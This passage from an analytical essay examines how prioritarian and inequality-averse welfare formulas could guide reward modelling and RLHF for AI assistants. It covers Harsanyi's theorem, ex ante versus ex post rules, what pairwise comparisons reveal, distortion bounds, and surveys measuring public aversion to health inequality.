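plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. The second half of the Pareto condition makes every weight a positive.

The theorem excludes giving group B a weight that shrinks as B's utility rises, but a developer could accept all three premises and still give B a fixed weight of 7. Equal weights require a further assumption of impartiality and a common scale for everyone's utility.

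*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) takes the population's average utility as the right target for a reward model and cites Harsanyi's theorem as the justification. But Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank gambles, while the paper's utilities predict which of two answers a person will pick. The theorem supports the target only if the two kinds of utility match.

Applying the theorem to well-being requires one more assumption, which philosophers call Bernoulli: a gamble is as good for a person as the well-being they can expect from it. Utility is then just well-being, and V sums well-being without first applying a curve to it. A prioritarian who accepts Bernoulli and wants society to maximise expected value must therefore reject ex ante Pareto. To keep ex ante Pareto, they must give up the second premise instead.

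One can also reject Bernoulli. A chance of losing some well-being may be worse for a person than an equal chance of gaining the same amount is good. The conflict then disappears only if the curve that describes this caution is g, because Harsanyi's sum of utilities is then the prioritarian score.

### Two policies and a coin

Suppose policy S gives two people 0.5 each for certain. Under policy L, a fair coin toss decides which of them gets 1 and which gets 0.1. Each person expects 0.55 under L, so given Bernoulli's hypothesis, both are better off with L before the toss. But whichever way the coin lands, the square roots of their outcomes sum to 1.32 under L, compared with 1.41 under S.

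The table also includes a variant of L in which either both people get 1 or both get 0.1. In every rule except the first, g is the square root.

| Rule | S | L | L with shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total well-being | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Apply g to each person's expected level, then add (ex ante) | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Apply g to each outcome, add, then take the expectation (ex post) | 1.41 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
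| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The ex ante rule selects L, which both people would also choose. But anyone who uses the rule knows in advance that, however the toss turns out, L will produce an outcome they consider worse than S.

The ex post rule chooses S, even though S is worse in expectation for everyone. Parfit defends this kind of choice with a case in which Tom and Ted have equal chances of being the one who is very badly off, at level 10, while the other is at 80. One act would raise the badly off person to 20, and another would raise the well-off person to 91. The second act has the higher expected benefit for each of them. The first is therefore worse in expectation for both, which is easily confused with being worse for both, but only the latter seems clearly wrong. One of them is certain to be badly off, and the first act is better for that person,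 so not knowing which of them it is gives no reason to help the well-off one instead.

This defence is weaker when everyone shares the same luck, because no one loses while someone else wins. The ex post rule still ranks S above the shared gamble. The rule that averages the equally distributed equivalent ranks S above L but below the shared gamble, and these seem to me the most natural answers.

 Its drawback is that the ranking of two gambles can depend on people whom neither gamble affects.

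### The same choice in reinforcement learning

A developer faces the same choice when deciding whether to average before or after applying the welfare formula. Kim and colleagues call averaging first, which is the ex ante rule, "scalarised expected return", and they call applying the formula first "expected scalarised return". With a power mean at p = 0.5, the square-root case, L scores higher than S under scalarised expected return (0.55 to 0.50), but S scores higher than L under expected scalarised return (0.50 to 0.43).

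The last step of a power mean, which turns the average back into a welfare level, never changes the ranking when outcomes are certain, but it can under risk. Expected scalarised return with a power mean is the rule in the last row of the table, so it ranks the shared gamble above S, while a plain sum of square roots ranks S higher. Two teams that both say they average square-root welfare over runs could therefore train for different policies.

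Hall and colleagues extend the problem to repeated decisions. In their example, a controller assigns a task twice and aims to minimise the highest cost to any agent. Each time, one agent can do the task at a cost of 10, or two agents can split it at a cost of 8 each.

- If the controller looks at expected total costs, tossing a coin each time is as good as taking turns, because each agent expects a total of 10.
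- If it looks at actual total costs, taking turns is better, because the coin picks the same agent twice half the time.
- If it looks at actual costs in each round separately, it splits the task both times, and each agent ends up with 16.

Hall and colleagues also simulated a bus operator dividing spare buses between a city and a suburb. Maximin applied to expected benefits nearly equalised the two areas in a typical week, but left a large gap in a week when city demand was high every day.

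Prioritarians also disagree about whether to give priority to people who are worse off now or to people whose lives as a whole are worse. Suppose Ruth is suffering now but has had a better life than Jane, and we can either relieve Ruth's suffering or give Jane a slightly larger benefit. Parfit distinguishes whole-life prioritarians, who would help Jane, from temporal prioritarians, who would help Ruth. For an assistant, the equivalent question is whether a user counts as badly off after one terrible conversation or only after a poor record over many.

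### Risks within one life and conflicts between lives

The same curve can describe a cautious person's attitude to risk or a society's attitude to inequality. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, note that the two are mathematically similar but call the difference in substance "profound". Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue that prioritarians overlook this difference.

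The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates their argument with a patient called Anandi, who will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, each equally likely. She needs treatment before anyone knows which.

| Treatment | Her level if severe | Her level if slight | Expected level | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.29 |

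The second treatment gives Anandi more expected well-being and affects no one else, but the ex post rule chooses the first. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this choice ignores a good justification a doctor could give Anandi herself for the second treatment, namely that it offered her better prospects.

Now suppose there are two patients and no uncertainty. Bernard has the severe impairment, and treatment would raise him from 2 to 4. Chimwala has the slight one, and treatment would raise her from 7 to 10. The levels match Anandi's, so the ex post rule favours treating Bernard exactly when it favours treating Anandi for the severe impairment. But Anandi's possible gain could make up for her own possible loss, whereas Chimwala's gain would not benefit Bernard. In *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* (2012), Otsuka separately faults prioritarians for ignoring what they could justify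 to a single person and for ignoring the competing claims of different people.

Parfit's main reply returns to the case of Tom and Ted. Otsuka agrees that when one of the two is certain to be badly off, we should help that person, even though this lowers the expected benefit for both. Parfit then removes Ted from the case. Tom's prospects do not change, so if the larger expected benefit did not answer his complaint when Ted was there, it is hard to see why it would now. This is a strong reply to anyone who chooses S over L, as Otsuka's view suggests, but it has no force against someone who would choose L.

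Parfit also tries to show that priority matters where there is no inequality. He imagines one world in which fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony, and another in which a billion people each suffer one minute. The second world contains more agony in total, about 1,900 years against 1,500, but the first seems far worse. Priority to the worse off can explain this judgment, but a concern for equality can't, because everyone within each world is equally badly off.

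Other prioritarians concede part of the objection. Some apply the curve only to conflicts between people and judge Anandi's case by her expected well-being. *Prioritarianism: A (Pluralist) Defence* accepts that one-person cases are different but attributes the difference to autonomy, since people are entitled to take risks with their own lives. Parfit agrees that a doctor should follow a conscious patient's wishes, and recommends caution only when the patient can't be consulted. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons*, conclude that simple egalitarianism, which is concerned only with unequal outcomes, can't account for the difference between one-person and two-person cases either.

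The objection applies only to the ex post rule. The ex ante rule and the expected equally distributed equivalent both choose the treatment with the higher expected well-being for Anandi. In training, the objection therefore counts against applying a concave curve to each conversation's score. Suppose half of one user's questions are hard and half are easy, and two versions of an assistant serve that user at the levels in Anandi's table. Applying a square root to each conversation's score selects the version that serves the user less well on average, and nobody else gains. A developer can avoid this by first averaging each person's scores and then applying the curve to those averages, which still gives priority to the people the assistant serves worst.

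Scores must be averaged separately for each person. If an assistant always gives half of a group answers that score 1 and the other half answers that score 0.1, the group's average is 0.55, but no member can expect 0.55, and the good answers some members get do not compensate the others.

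## What pairwise comparisons can and cannot reveal about who benefits

Weighting people by how well off they are requires a measure of well-being that is comparable from one person to another. A pairwise comparison shows only which of two answers a person prefers, not how well off either answer leaves them.

### Scores without a zero or a unit

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study training data that labels every comparison by group. They fit a separate reward for each group, then use a welfare formula to choose one policy for everyone. In their example, two equally large groups disagree about three responses, one of which, B, is a compromise. If the developer pools the comparisons, every pair splits 50–50, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. With separate rewards, both Nash welfare (the product of the scores) and maximin choose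 B.

| Response | Party 1 | Party 2 | Product | Lowest | Product, party 1 raised by 1 | Lowest, party 1 raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns add 1 to each of party 1's scores. This changes none of the predicted choices, but both formulas now select C, party 2's favourite, because party 1 appears well off under every option. More comparisons would not help the developer decide which version of the scores is right.

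The unit is missing too. Suppose members of group g choose between two responses with probability σ(κ(u − u′)), where u and u′ are the benefits they get and κ is how consistently their labels follow those benefits. The fitted scores are then

r = κu + c,

where c is an arbitrary constant. Each group can have its own κ and its own c. If one group's scores are twice as spread out as another's, its members may have twice as much at stake, or they may just label more consistently.

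Noisy labels shrink a group's score gaps. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about two responses. Group A picks the first response 65% of the time, a score gap of 0.62, and group B picks the second 75% of the time, a gap of 1.10. A developer who averages the two groups' scores chooses the second response. Now suppose half of B's labels are random clicks, perhaps because its annotators are rushed or reading in a second language. B then picks the second response only 62.5% of the time, its gap falls to 0.51, and the first response wins even though B's preferences haven't changed. The smaller gap also makes B's shortfall from its favourite response look smaller, so a formula that prioritises large shortfalls would give B less priority.

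*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a condition under which a developer can recover the noise scale for a prompt. The developer must know how many points of reward each grade of preference, such as "slightly better", is worth. When there are three responses and every pair is compared, the method works only if the margin between the best and the worst differs from the sum of the other two margins. To compare groups this way, the developer would also need to assume that "slightly better" is worth the same number of points in each group.

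### Rescaling every group to run from 0 to 1

The example from Zhong and colleagues produces a sensible result because both parties' rewards already run from 0 for their worst response to 1 for their best. A developer could put any fitted scores on this scale by subtracting each group's lowest score and dividing by that group's range. This removes both the arbitrary constant and the effect of a uniformly higher or lower κ.

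Rescaling relies on the strong assumption that the best and worst responses are equally far apart for everyone. If one group is choosing between two tones of voice and another between correct and dangerous medical advice, rescaling treats their stakes as equal.

The result also depends on which responses are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a response D that is as bad as A for party 2 and, for party 1, is as far below C as A is above C. After rescaling, party 1's scores for A, B, C and D are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, while party 2's scores for A, B and C stay the same. The product is now 0.375 for B and 0.5 for C, so adding D, which neither party wants, changes the winner from B to C.

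Rescaling poses a more basic problem for prioritarians because it erases the kind of disadvantage that a level-dependent weight is meant to correct. For the second-language users whose phrasing the model misreads, the best available answer would score 1, like everyone else's, even if it barely helped them.

Zhong and colleagues take the list of parties and their moral weights as given. Their method estimates each party's preferences from limited data and allows for the uncertainty in those estimates, but it doesn't show that a reward of 0.5 is equally good for two parties.

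### What pooled training maximises

Most pipelines pool everyone's comparisons instead of fitting separate rewards. Under idealised conditions, pooling ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a given response to a randomly drawn alternative.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change to any one score can't improve the fit. Setting the derivative for response y to zero gives

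Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is how often y wins, and the right side is how often the model predicts it will win. The right side increases with r(y), so a response that wins more often must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data on one prompt and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so pooled training puts B first although most people prefer A. The 40% get their first choice because they rank A last, and the Borda score uses a person's ranking as a rough substitute for strength of preference. If the developer removes C, A beats B by 60 to 40. A also wins with all three responses present if the developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's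 choice before training.

The ranking is only a rough substitute because once users almost always pick one option, a stronger preference barely changes their choices. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users prefer one option by a single point of utility, while the other 30% prefer the alternative by much more, say 10 points. Users in the majority pick their favourite 73% of the time, and the rest almost always pick the alternative, so a preference ten times as strong moves a group's choices only about twice as far from an even split. Overall, the majority's option wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although it is worse by 2.3 points on average.

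Aouad and colleagues express this as a hidden weight. For linear preferences and normally distributed comparisons, pooled training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over their choices, where p is the probability that they pick a given response. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who is undecided and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% sure. People who feel strongly, perhaps because they have a lot at stake, therefore have less influence than the strength of their preferences would justify. Clicking at random doesn't help a group, though, because it pulls the group's win rates towards 50% without revealing any preference.

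The number of labels each group supplies also matters. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if preferences are linear and the questions in training match those in use, pooled training gives each person the same expected benefit as a lottery. For every question, the lottery picks an annotator at random and follows that person's choice. A group that supplies 5% of the labels on every question has a 5% chance of being picked, however badly the model serves it, so its share of the labels works as a fixed group weight.

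Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, so the scores can fail to preserve even the Borda ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) describes a proof that a Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

### An even split looks like indifference

Halpern and colleagues illustrate the information problem with two responses. The first gives every annotator a utility of 2, while the second gives half of them 3 and half of them 1. The average utility is the same, but the first response has higher Nash welfare and ranks higher under any level of inequality aversion above zero.

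Half the annotators prefer each response, so the comparisons split 50–50. They would split the same way if both responses gave everyone 2, or if the first response were divisive instead of the second. If each annotator answers only once, the three cases produce identical data. An egalitarian developer should avoid the divisive response, but has no way to tell which one, if either, is divisive.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate three possible sources of a 50–50 split: random noise, lasting disagreement, and people who have no preference but must pick something. Letting annotators abstain reveals the third. Asking each annotator the same question twice distinguishes the other two. In both cases, different annotators disagree with each other half the time, but only annotators answering at random contradict themselves. This works only if the second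 answer is a fresh judgment, because an annotator who remembers a random first answer and repeats it will appear to have a lasting preference.

Two answers from each person can distinguish a divided population from one that picks at random, even if the answers are about different prompts. Suppose half of a population always wants short replies and half always wants long ones. Each comparison of a short reply with a long one splits evenly, as it would if everyone picked at random. But if each person makes this comparison for two different prompts, everyone in the divided population picks the same length both times, while only half of the people picking at random do.

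Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this idea in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They describe each response by a list of features and each person by a list of preferences over those features. A person's utility from a response is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by that person's preference for the feature. One comparison per person reveals the population's average preferences. When the comparisons cover all directions evenly, the difference between the response a person chooses and the one they reject points, on average, towards that person's preferences, so averaging over people gives the population's average.

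The average isn't enough to measure inequality, because a population split between opposite preferences has the same average as many other populations. Two comparisons per person also show which preferences occur together. With enough people, these comparisons identify the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then maximise, for example, average utility minus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of utility. In the example above, this objective gives the first response a score of 2 and the second a score of 2 minus the penalty.

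The theorem has demanding conditions:

- Utilities are linear in the known features.
- Every person's preference list has the same overall length, so nobody cares more than anyone else in total.
- For any direction in the feature space, the developer can find two responses that differ in that direction.

Ge and colleagues also show that one question per person is enough if people answer only when they strongly prefer a response, provided that "strongly" means the same amount of utility to everyone. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study a similar model with Bradley–Terry choices. Halpern and colleagues report that in this model, too, one comparison per annotator cannot support an egalitarian objective but two can.

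The developer also has to record which answers came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without annotator information, no estimator that minimises a loss over the data can reliably recover how much preferences vary between users.

Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't establish a zero point for their utility. If every answer an assistant gives someone is useless, more comparisons only show which useless answer that person likes best. Ge and colleagues' model leaves out the arbitrary constant in each person's utilities. They also consider Nash welfare, which requires every utility to be positive, but comparisons can't confirm that. Two comparisons per person can therefore identify who holds minority preferences, but not whom the model serves badly.

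### How much average benefit pooled training can lose

Comparisons can mislead even a developer who gives nobody priority. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the average utility they might have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same κ.

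If each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

once there are many possible responses. This is about 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.5 at κ = 5 and 5 at κ = 10. It may seem odd that more consistent labels make the guarantee worse. But when people sometimes choose against their own preferences, the frequency of those choices shows how strong the preferences are. When nearly everyone always picks their favourite, that information is lost.

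In the proof's construction at κ = 5, about 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other responses and nothing from the special one. The minority is just large enough that every comparison splits 50–50. The special response gives an average utility of about 0.025 and the others just under 0.010, but no method can identify it from the comparisons.

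Standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, about 6.4 at κ = 5, when there is no limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point. With a drift limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with κ. The reward model may fit frequently compared responses well and rarely compared ones badly, and the drift limit can restrict the language model to the rarely compared ones.

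An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum, with or without a drift limit. It trains towards a mix of responses that no other allowed mix would beat in an average head-to-head comparison. Aouad and colleagues instead propose training the reward model to agree with as many recorded choices as possible. This method recovers the correct ranking by average utility if preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. In simulations with AI personas modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. Preferences in the 70/30 example aren't symmetric, so the method would still choose the majority's option.

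Gölz and colleagues reach different conclusions from Ge and colleagues because their assumptions differ. Ge and colleagues recover the best response for the average from one comparison per person, but they fix everyone's overall strength of preference and let the developer ask about every direction. Gölz and colleagues allow a minority to care a hundred times as much as the majority.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee of minimum distortion to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. Their method can give different groups different answers and needs only one comparison per user. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured the benefit with other people's ratings. The mean distortion for the worst group was 1.08, compared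 with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, so that group got roughly 93% of its best possible benefit instead of 78%.

These percentages compare each group with its own best fixed mix of answers, which avoids comparing one group with another. But a group whose best available answer is poor can still score 100%. A developer could use this method to ensure that no group gets much less than the model can offer it, but not to decide which group most needs a better model.

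### Where a usable scale could come from

Ratings are the most direct alternative. An annotator could rate each answer from 0, "no help at all", to 10, "solved my problem completely". These descriptions give the scale a zero and a unit if people interpret them the same way. If one group rates politely and another harshly, a level-dependent weight would favor the harsh raters. Ge and colleagues also note that people find it hard to report utilities as numbers. People can more easily say whether a preference is strong or weak, and many datasets already record this, but these responses measure only differences.

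Comparisons can supply a zero if one of the options is always "no answer". Aouad and colleagues' model includes such an option and sets its utility to 0 for everyone. Subtracting each group's score for "no answer" from its other scores cancels the arbitrary constant. At an inequality aversion of exactly 1, the developer doesn't need a common unit either. The Atkinson formula then ranks policies by a weighted product of the groups' levels, so multiplying one group's levels by 10 multiplies every policy's product by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. At any other positive level of inequality aversion, the unit can change the ranking.

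This approach measures what the assistant adds but doesn't measure how well off its users are. Getting no answer to a medical question is a minor inconvenience for someone who can phone a doctor but may be dangerous for someone who can't. The formula also fails if a group would be better off with no answer than with the one it gets.

Task success seems the most promising measure where it applies. The developer records whether the code ran, the application was accepted or the student passed the next exercise. A success rate has a true zero, so the Atkinson weight is well defined. Using the rates as levels of benefit still treats one success as equally valuable to everyone, much as health economists treat a QALY. That is easier to defend for two people filling in the same benefits form than for one person renewing a visa and another planning dinner. The developer must also compare similar tasks,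 or a group that asks harder questions will appear badly served. Many conversations, such as those about grief or politics, have no outcome to record as a success.

Response times are easier to collect. Halpern and colleagues note that the time an annotator takes to choose can give information about strength of preference that the choice alone does not. A quick choice may mean that one answer was much better. But people reading in a second language take longer whatever they prefer, so a developer who ignored reading speed would underestimate how strong their preferences are. Response times also don't establish a zero point for measuring benefit.

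Some rules avoid the problem by ignoring strength of preference. A developer could settle each question by a weighted vote, which uses only which response each person prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody can gain from misreporting their preferences under such a rule. Micha describes another rule, based on majority contests, that never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers. Voting rules can include fixed group weights, for example by counting one group's votes twice, but they can't include weights that depend on people's welfare levels, because votes don't measure those levels. Voting rules can also impose a large loss on a small group to satisfy a majority's slight preference.

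A floor on each person's benefit comes closer to prioritarianism. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure benefit relative to choosing at random between the two answers, and require that nobody's benefit fall below a set level. The best policy then maximises a weighted sum that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. If the floor is zero, meaning nobody does worse than under random choice, checking it doesn't require a common unit, because multiplying someone's utilities by 10 doesn't change whether their benefit is above or below zero.

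In data from 2,387 people who compared language model responses, pooled training left some people worse off than random choice would have. Setting a floor at the level of random choice prevented this but lowered the average benefit. To apply the floor, the developer needs enough choices from each person to estimate that person's preferences. The floor also protects people only from answers worse than a random pick, so someone above it can still get very little from the assistant if both answers on offer are poor.

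## Surveys that put a number on aversion to health inequality

Health economists also ask people to choose between two options, but unlike people comparing chatbot answers, these respondents are told how many healthy years each group would get under each option. Their choices therefore show how much total health they would give up to narrow the gap between groups.

### Seven choices between two programmes

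The usual method is the benefit trade-off. In the English survey, Robson and colleagues told respondents that the richest fifth of people in England could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. Respondents then chose between two government programmes or said the two were equally good. Programme A always gave the richest fifth 7 more years and the poorest fifth 3. Programme B always gave the richest fifth 3 more years, but its gain for the poorest fifth started at 8 years and fell by one year with each choice.

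| Choice | Extra years for the poorest under B | Both groups' extra years under B (A gives 10) | ε if this is the last choice of B | Weight on the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | −0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 2.67 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 5.36 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 10.95 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | none | none |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | none | none |

The last two columns come from the Dutch survey, in which Robson and colleagues used the same starting levels and the same seven choices.

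The point where a person switches from B to A determines ε. Suppose someone picks B five times and then A twice. They prefer B when it gives the poorest 4 years but not when it gives 3, so the researchers assume that they would be indifferent at 3.5. At that point, A leaves the two groups at 65 and 81 years, and B leaves them at 65.5 and 77. The researchers then look for the ε at which both outcomes have the same equally distributed equivalent:

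65^(1−ε) + 81^(1−ε) = 65.5^(1−ε) + 77^(1−ε).

This person's ε is 10.95. They would take four years from the richest to give the poorest half a year, which is a leak of 87.5% in terms of Okun's leaky bucket. Someone who switches one choice earlier has an ε of 5.36 and accepts a leak of 62.5%, close to the 60% that Okun himself accepted.

A person who cares only about total health should pick B in the first choice, call the programmes equally good in the second, and pick A in every later choice. That pattern gives an ε of 0. But someone who breaks the tie in the second choice in favour of the poorest gets an ε of 0.79 and counts as averse to inequality, so the method probably understates how many people are close to maximising total health.

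In the sixth choice, both programmes give the poorest group three years, but B gives the richest group four fewer years than A does, so people who follow maximin are indifferent. Anyone who picks B is levelling down. In the seventh choice, B is worse for both groups. No value of ε fits a preference for B in these choices, because the Atkinson formula never ranks an outcome higher when some people lose and nobody gains. The researchers call people who give these answers egalitarians.

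ε is infinite for respondents who follow maximin and undefined for egalitarians, so a survey that includes both has no meaningful average ε. Robson and colleagues instead report the median, which depends only on the order of the answers.

### What the English respondents chose

The English survey produced 244 usable sets of answers, which the researchers reweighted to match the population by age, gender, income and education. They sorted the respondents into five groups:

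- 51% were weighted prioritarians, who gave the poorest extra weight but not absolute priority.
- 27% were egalitarians.
- 16% were "pro-rich", meaning that they would give up total health to favour the richest fifth.
- Almost 4% followed maximin.
- 3% maximised total health.

Overall, 82% of respondents would sacrifice some total health to narrow the gap. The median respondent switched between 4 and 3 years, which gives the ε of 10.95.

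The reported 95% confidence interval for ε runs from 10.95 to 10.95 because the method allows only a few values, and resampling the data almost never moved the median to another one. But the median respondent's point of indifference could lie anywhere between 3 and 4 years. A point of 4 years would give an ε of 7.43, while a point of 3 years would make ε infinite. The survey therefore shows that the median respondent's ε is above 7.43, and the figure of 10.95 depends on the convention of using the midpoint, 3.5 years.

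### The number applied to bowel cancer screening

Robson and colleagues applied their result to the two reminder letters for bowel cancer screening. In the original case study, *Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness Analysis of Health Care Programmes* (2015), Asaria, Griffin and colleagues expected the screening programme to improve average health but widen the gap between deprived and better-off areas.

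| Gain per 100,000 people | Universal reminder | Targeted reminder |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 4,000 | 3,850 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, ε = 10.95 | 3,260 | 3,310 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, Kolm α = 0.15 | 3,270 | 3,300 |

The adjustment for inequality removes 740 QALYs from the universal reminder's gain and 540 from the targeted one's, which puts the targeted reminder ahead. The final difference is small, about 1.5%. The ranking changes at an ε of about 8, or a Kolm parameter of 0.12.

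This threshold falls between the values for respondents who switch after the fourth choice (5.36) and after the fifth (10.95). If the median English respondent had switched one choice earlier, the universal reminder would have been the better option under the same calculation. It is the better option at the Dutch median of 5.36, although about 40% of the Dutch participants gave answers that favour the targeted reminder.

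### The Dutch survey and the weight on income

The Dutch researchers drew their participants from a panel recruited at random from the population register, whereas the American and Australian surveys below used commercial online panels. In June 2025, 1,101 people completed the survey. The researchers kept 472 who met all of these conditions:

- They answered at least one of two questions about reading graphs correctly, and at least three of five about the programmes.
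- They took at least five minutes.
- They passed a check that they did not prefer less health for everyone.
- Their answers fitted one of the recognised patterns, both with anonymous groups and with groups labelled by income.

Of those 472 respondents, 88% would give up some total health for more equality. About 73% were prioritarians, 14% egalitarians and 8% health maximisers. Only 3% would sacrifice total health to favour the healthier group.

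The researchers use the two rounds to calculate a fixed weight for income. Suppose a participant switches after the fourth choice when the groups are anonymous, which gives an ε of 5.36, but after the fifth when the labels show income. The researchers hold ε at 5.36 and calculate that an extra weight of about 2.9 on the poorest would explain the later switch. For a small gain, this extra weight multiplies the level-dependent weight of 2.6, so the participant values a year for the poorest about 7.4 times as much as a year for the richest.

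About 52% of the Dutch participants made the same choices in both rounds, which implies no fixed weight for income, while 31% gave extra weight to the poorest and 18% to the richest. In an earlier British experiment, the shares were 72%, 23% and 5%. A developer who wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have more support for a level-dependent weight than for a fixed weight on low-income users. However, all the Dutch participants saw the anonymous groups first, and some may have repeated their earlier answers.

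Robson and colleagues also show how to use the survey answers without choosing a single ε. They compared a policy that gives the poorer half of the population one extra healthy year with one that gives the richer half two, and used each participant's own parameters to calculate which policy that person would prefer. Between 66% and 71% would prefer the policy for the poorer half, depending on the formula. When each participant has both an ε and an income weight, the researchers recommend counting preferences this way, because the median ε combined with the median income weight might not match any participant's views.

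### Two American surveys and an Australian one

In *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, Slejko, Ricci and colleagues (2025) surveyed Americans between June and December 2023. They described the groups by several signs of social advantage instead of income alone, and assigned 69 healthy years to the better-off fifth and 59 to the worse-off fifth. Participants had to read a bar graph correctly, watch a tutorial and pass a two-question quiz before they saw the choices. The article's abstract gives 1,864 complete responses, but its text and flow chart give 2,064, of which 1,290 fitted a recognised pattern and 774 did not.

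The median ε was 12.12 and the weight on the worse-off fifth was 6.7. The drug company Genentech paid for the study, and one of its employees helped design the survey and write the article. Drug companies could benefit if equity weights made some medicines look more valuable, but researchers without this funding have found similar results.

In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) report a March 2023 survey with much less screening. They had no direct data on years of healthy life by income in the United States, so they estimated 58 for the poorest fifth and 72 for the richest. Of 965 participants, 440 gave usable answers. The median ε was 9.1 and the weight was about 7.

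The two American surveys produced similar weights but very different distributions of public opinion. Slejko and colleagues found that 88% of respondents were averse to inequality and 9% favoured the better-off. Shimamoto and colleagues found 66% and 33% for the same two groups. In their survey, 41% were egalitarians, at the opposite extreme from those who favoured the better-off. Only 21% were weighted prioritarians, although the median respondent was one of them.

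For *Aversion to income, ethnic, and geographic related health inequality* (2025), Boujaoude, Dalziel and colleagues asked 3,105 people in Australia to make five choices for each of three pairs of groups. They used life expectancy rather than healthy years because they thought people would understand it more easily. For the richest and poorest fifths, with life expectancies of 85 and 80 years, the median ε was 27.16, which means gains to the poorest fifth counted 5.2 times as much as gains to the richest. Gains to Indigenous Australians counted about six times as much as gains to other Australians, and gains to rural residents nearly five times as much as gains to people in major cities.

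| Survey | Completed | Usable | Averse to inequality | Median ε | Weight on the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | about 460–520 | 244 | 82% | 10.95 | 6.9 |
| US, Slejko and colleagues | 2,064 | 1,290 | 88% | 12.12 | 6.7 |
| US, Shimamoto and colleagues | 965 | 440 | 66% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Australia, income groups | 3,105 | 2,422 | 88% | 27.16 | 5.2 |
| Netherlands | 1,101 | 472 | 88% | 5.36 | 2.6 |

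The median respondents in England and in both American surveys gave the same seven answers, so their values of ε differ only because the researchers started from different levels of health. The Australian value is high partly because the two life expectancies in that survey are close together.

The Dutch researchers also list medians from other countries, including 3.52 in Norway and 13.9 in Japan. In Canada and in early Spanish surveys, the median respondent was an egalitarian, so no value of ε describes the result.

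How much these differences matter depends on the decision. For the reminder letters, the universal letter scores higher with the Norwegian and Dutch values, and the targeted letter scores higher with the others. For the fictional assistant with policies X, Y and Z, Y scores best with every value from 3.52 to 13.9, and Z scores best only with the Australian value. Applying these values to the assistant assumes that aversion to unequal health carries over to unequal service, which none of these surveys tested.

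### Fifteen British studies

The benefit trade-off is only one way to measure aversion to health inequality. McNamara, Holmes and colleagues (2019), in *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, screened 2,155 records and found 15 British studies that measured aversion to inequality in lifetime health. Eight found aversion, two found none and five gave mixed results.

All four studies that used the benefit trade-off found aversion. Of the other eleven, four found it, two did not and five had mixed results. These results support the existence of some aversion more than they support the large weights that the benefit trade-off produces. In one study, people said directly whom they would save first, and their answers gave a weight of only 1.37 to five more years for someone who would otherwise die at 60, relative to the same gain for someone who would otherwise die at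 80. In another, people chose between health profiles with several features, and their choices gave a weight of 0.94, slightly in favour of the person who would live longer.

Even where researchers could calculate ε, the results varied widely. Given 62 healthy years for England's poorest fifth and 74 for its richest, the estimates imply that the poorest fifth should get from about 2.8 to 166 times the weight of the richest, and one study's range extended to infinity.

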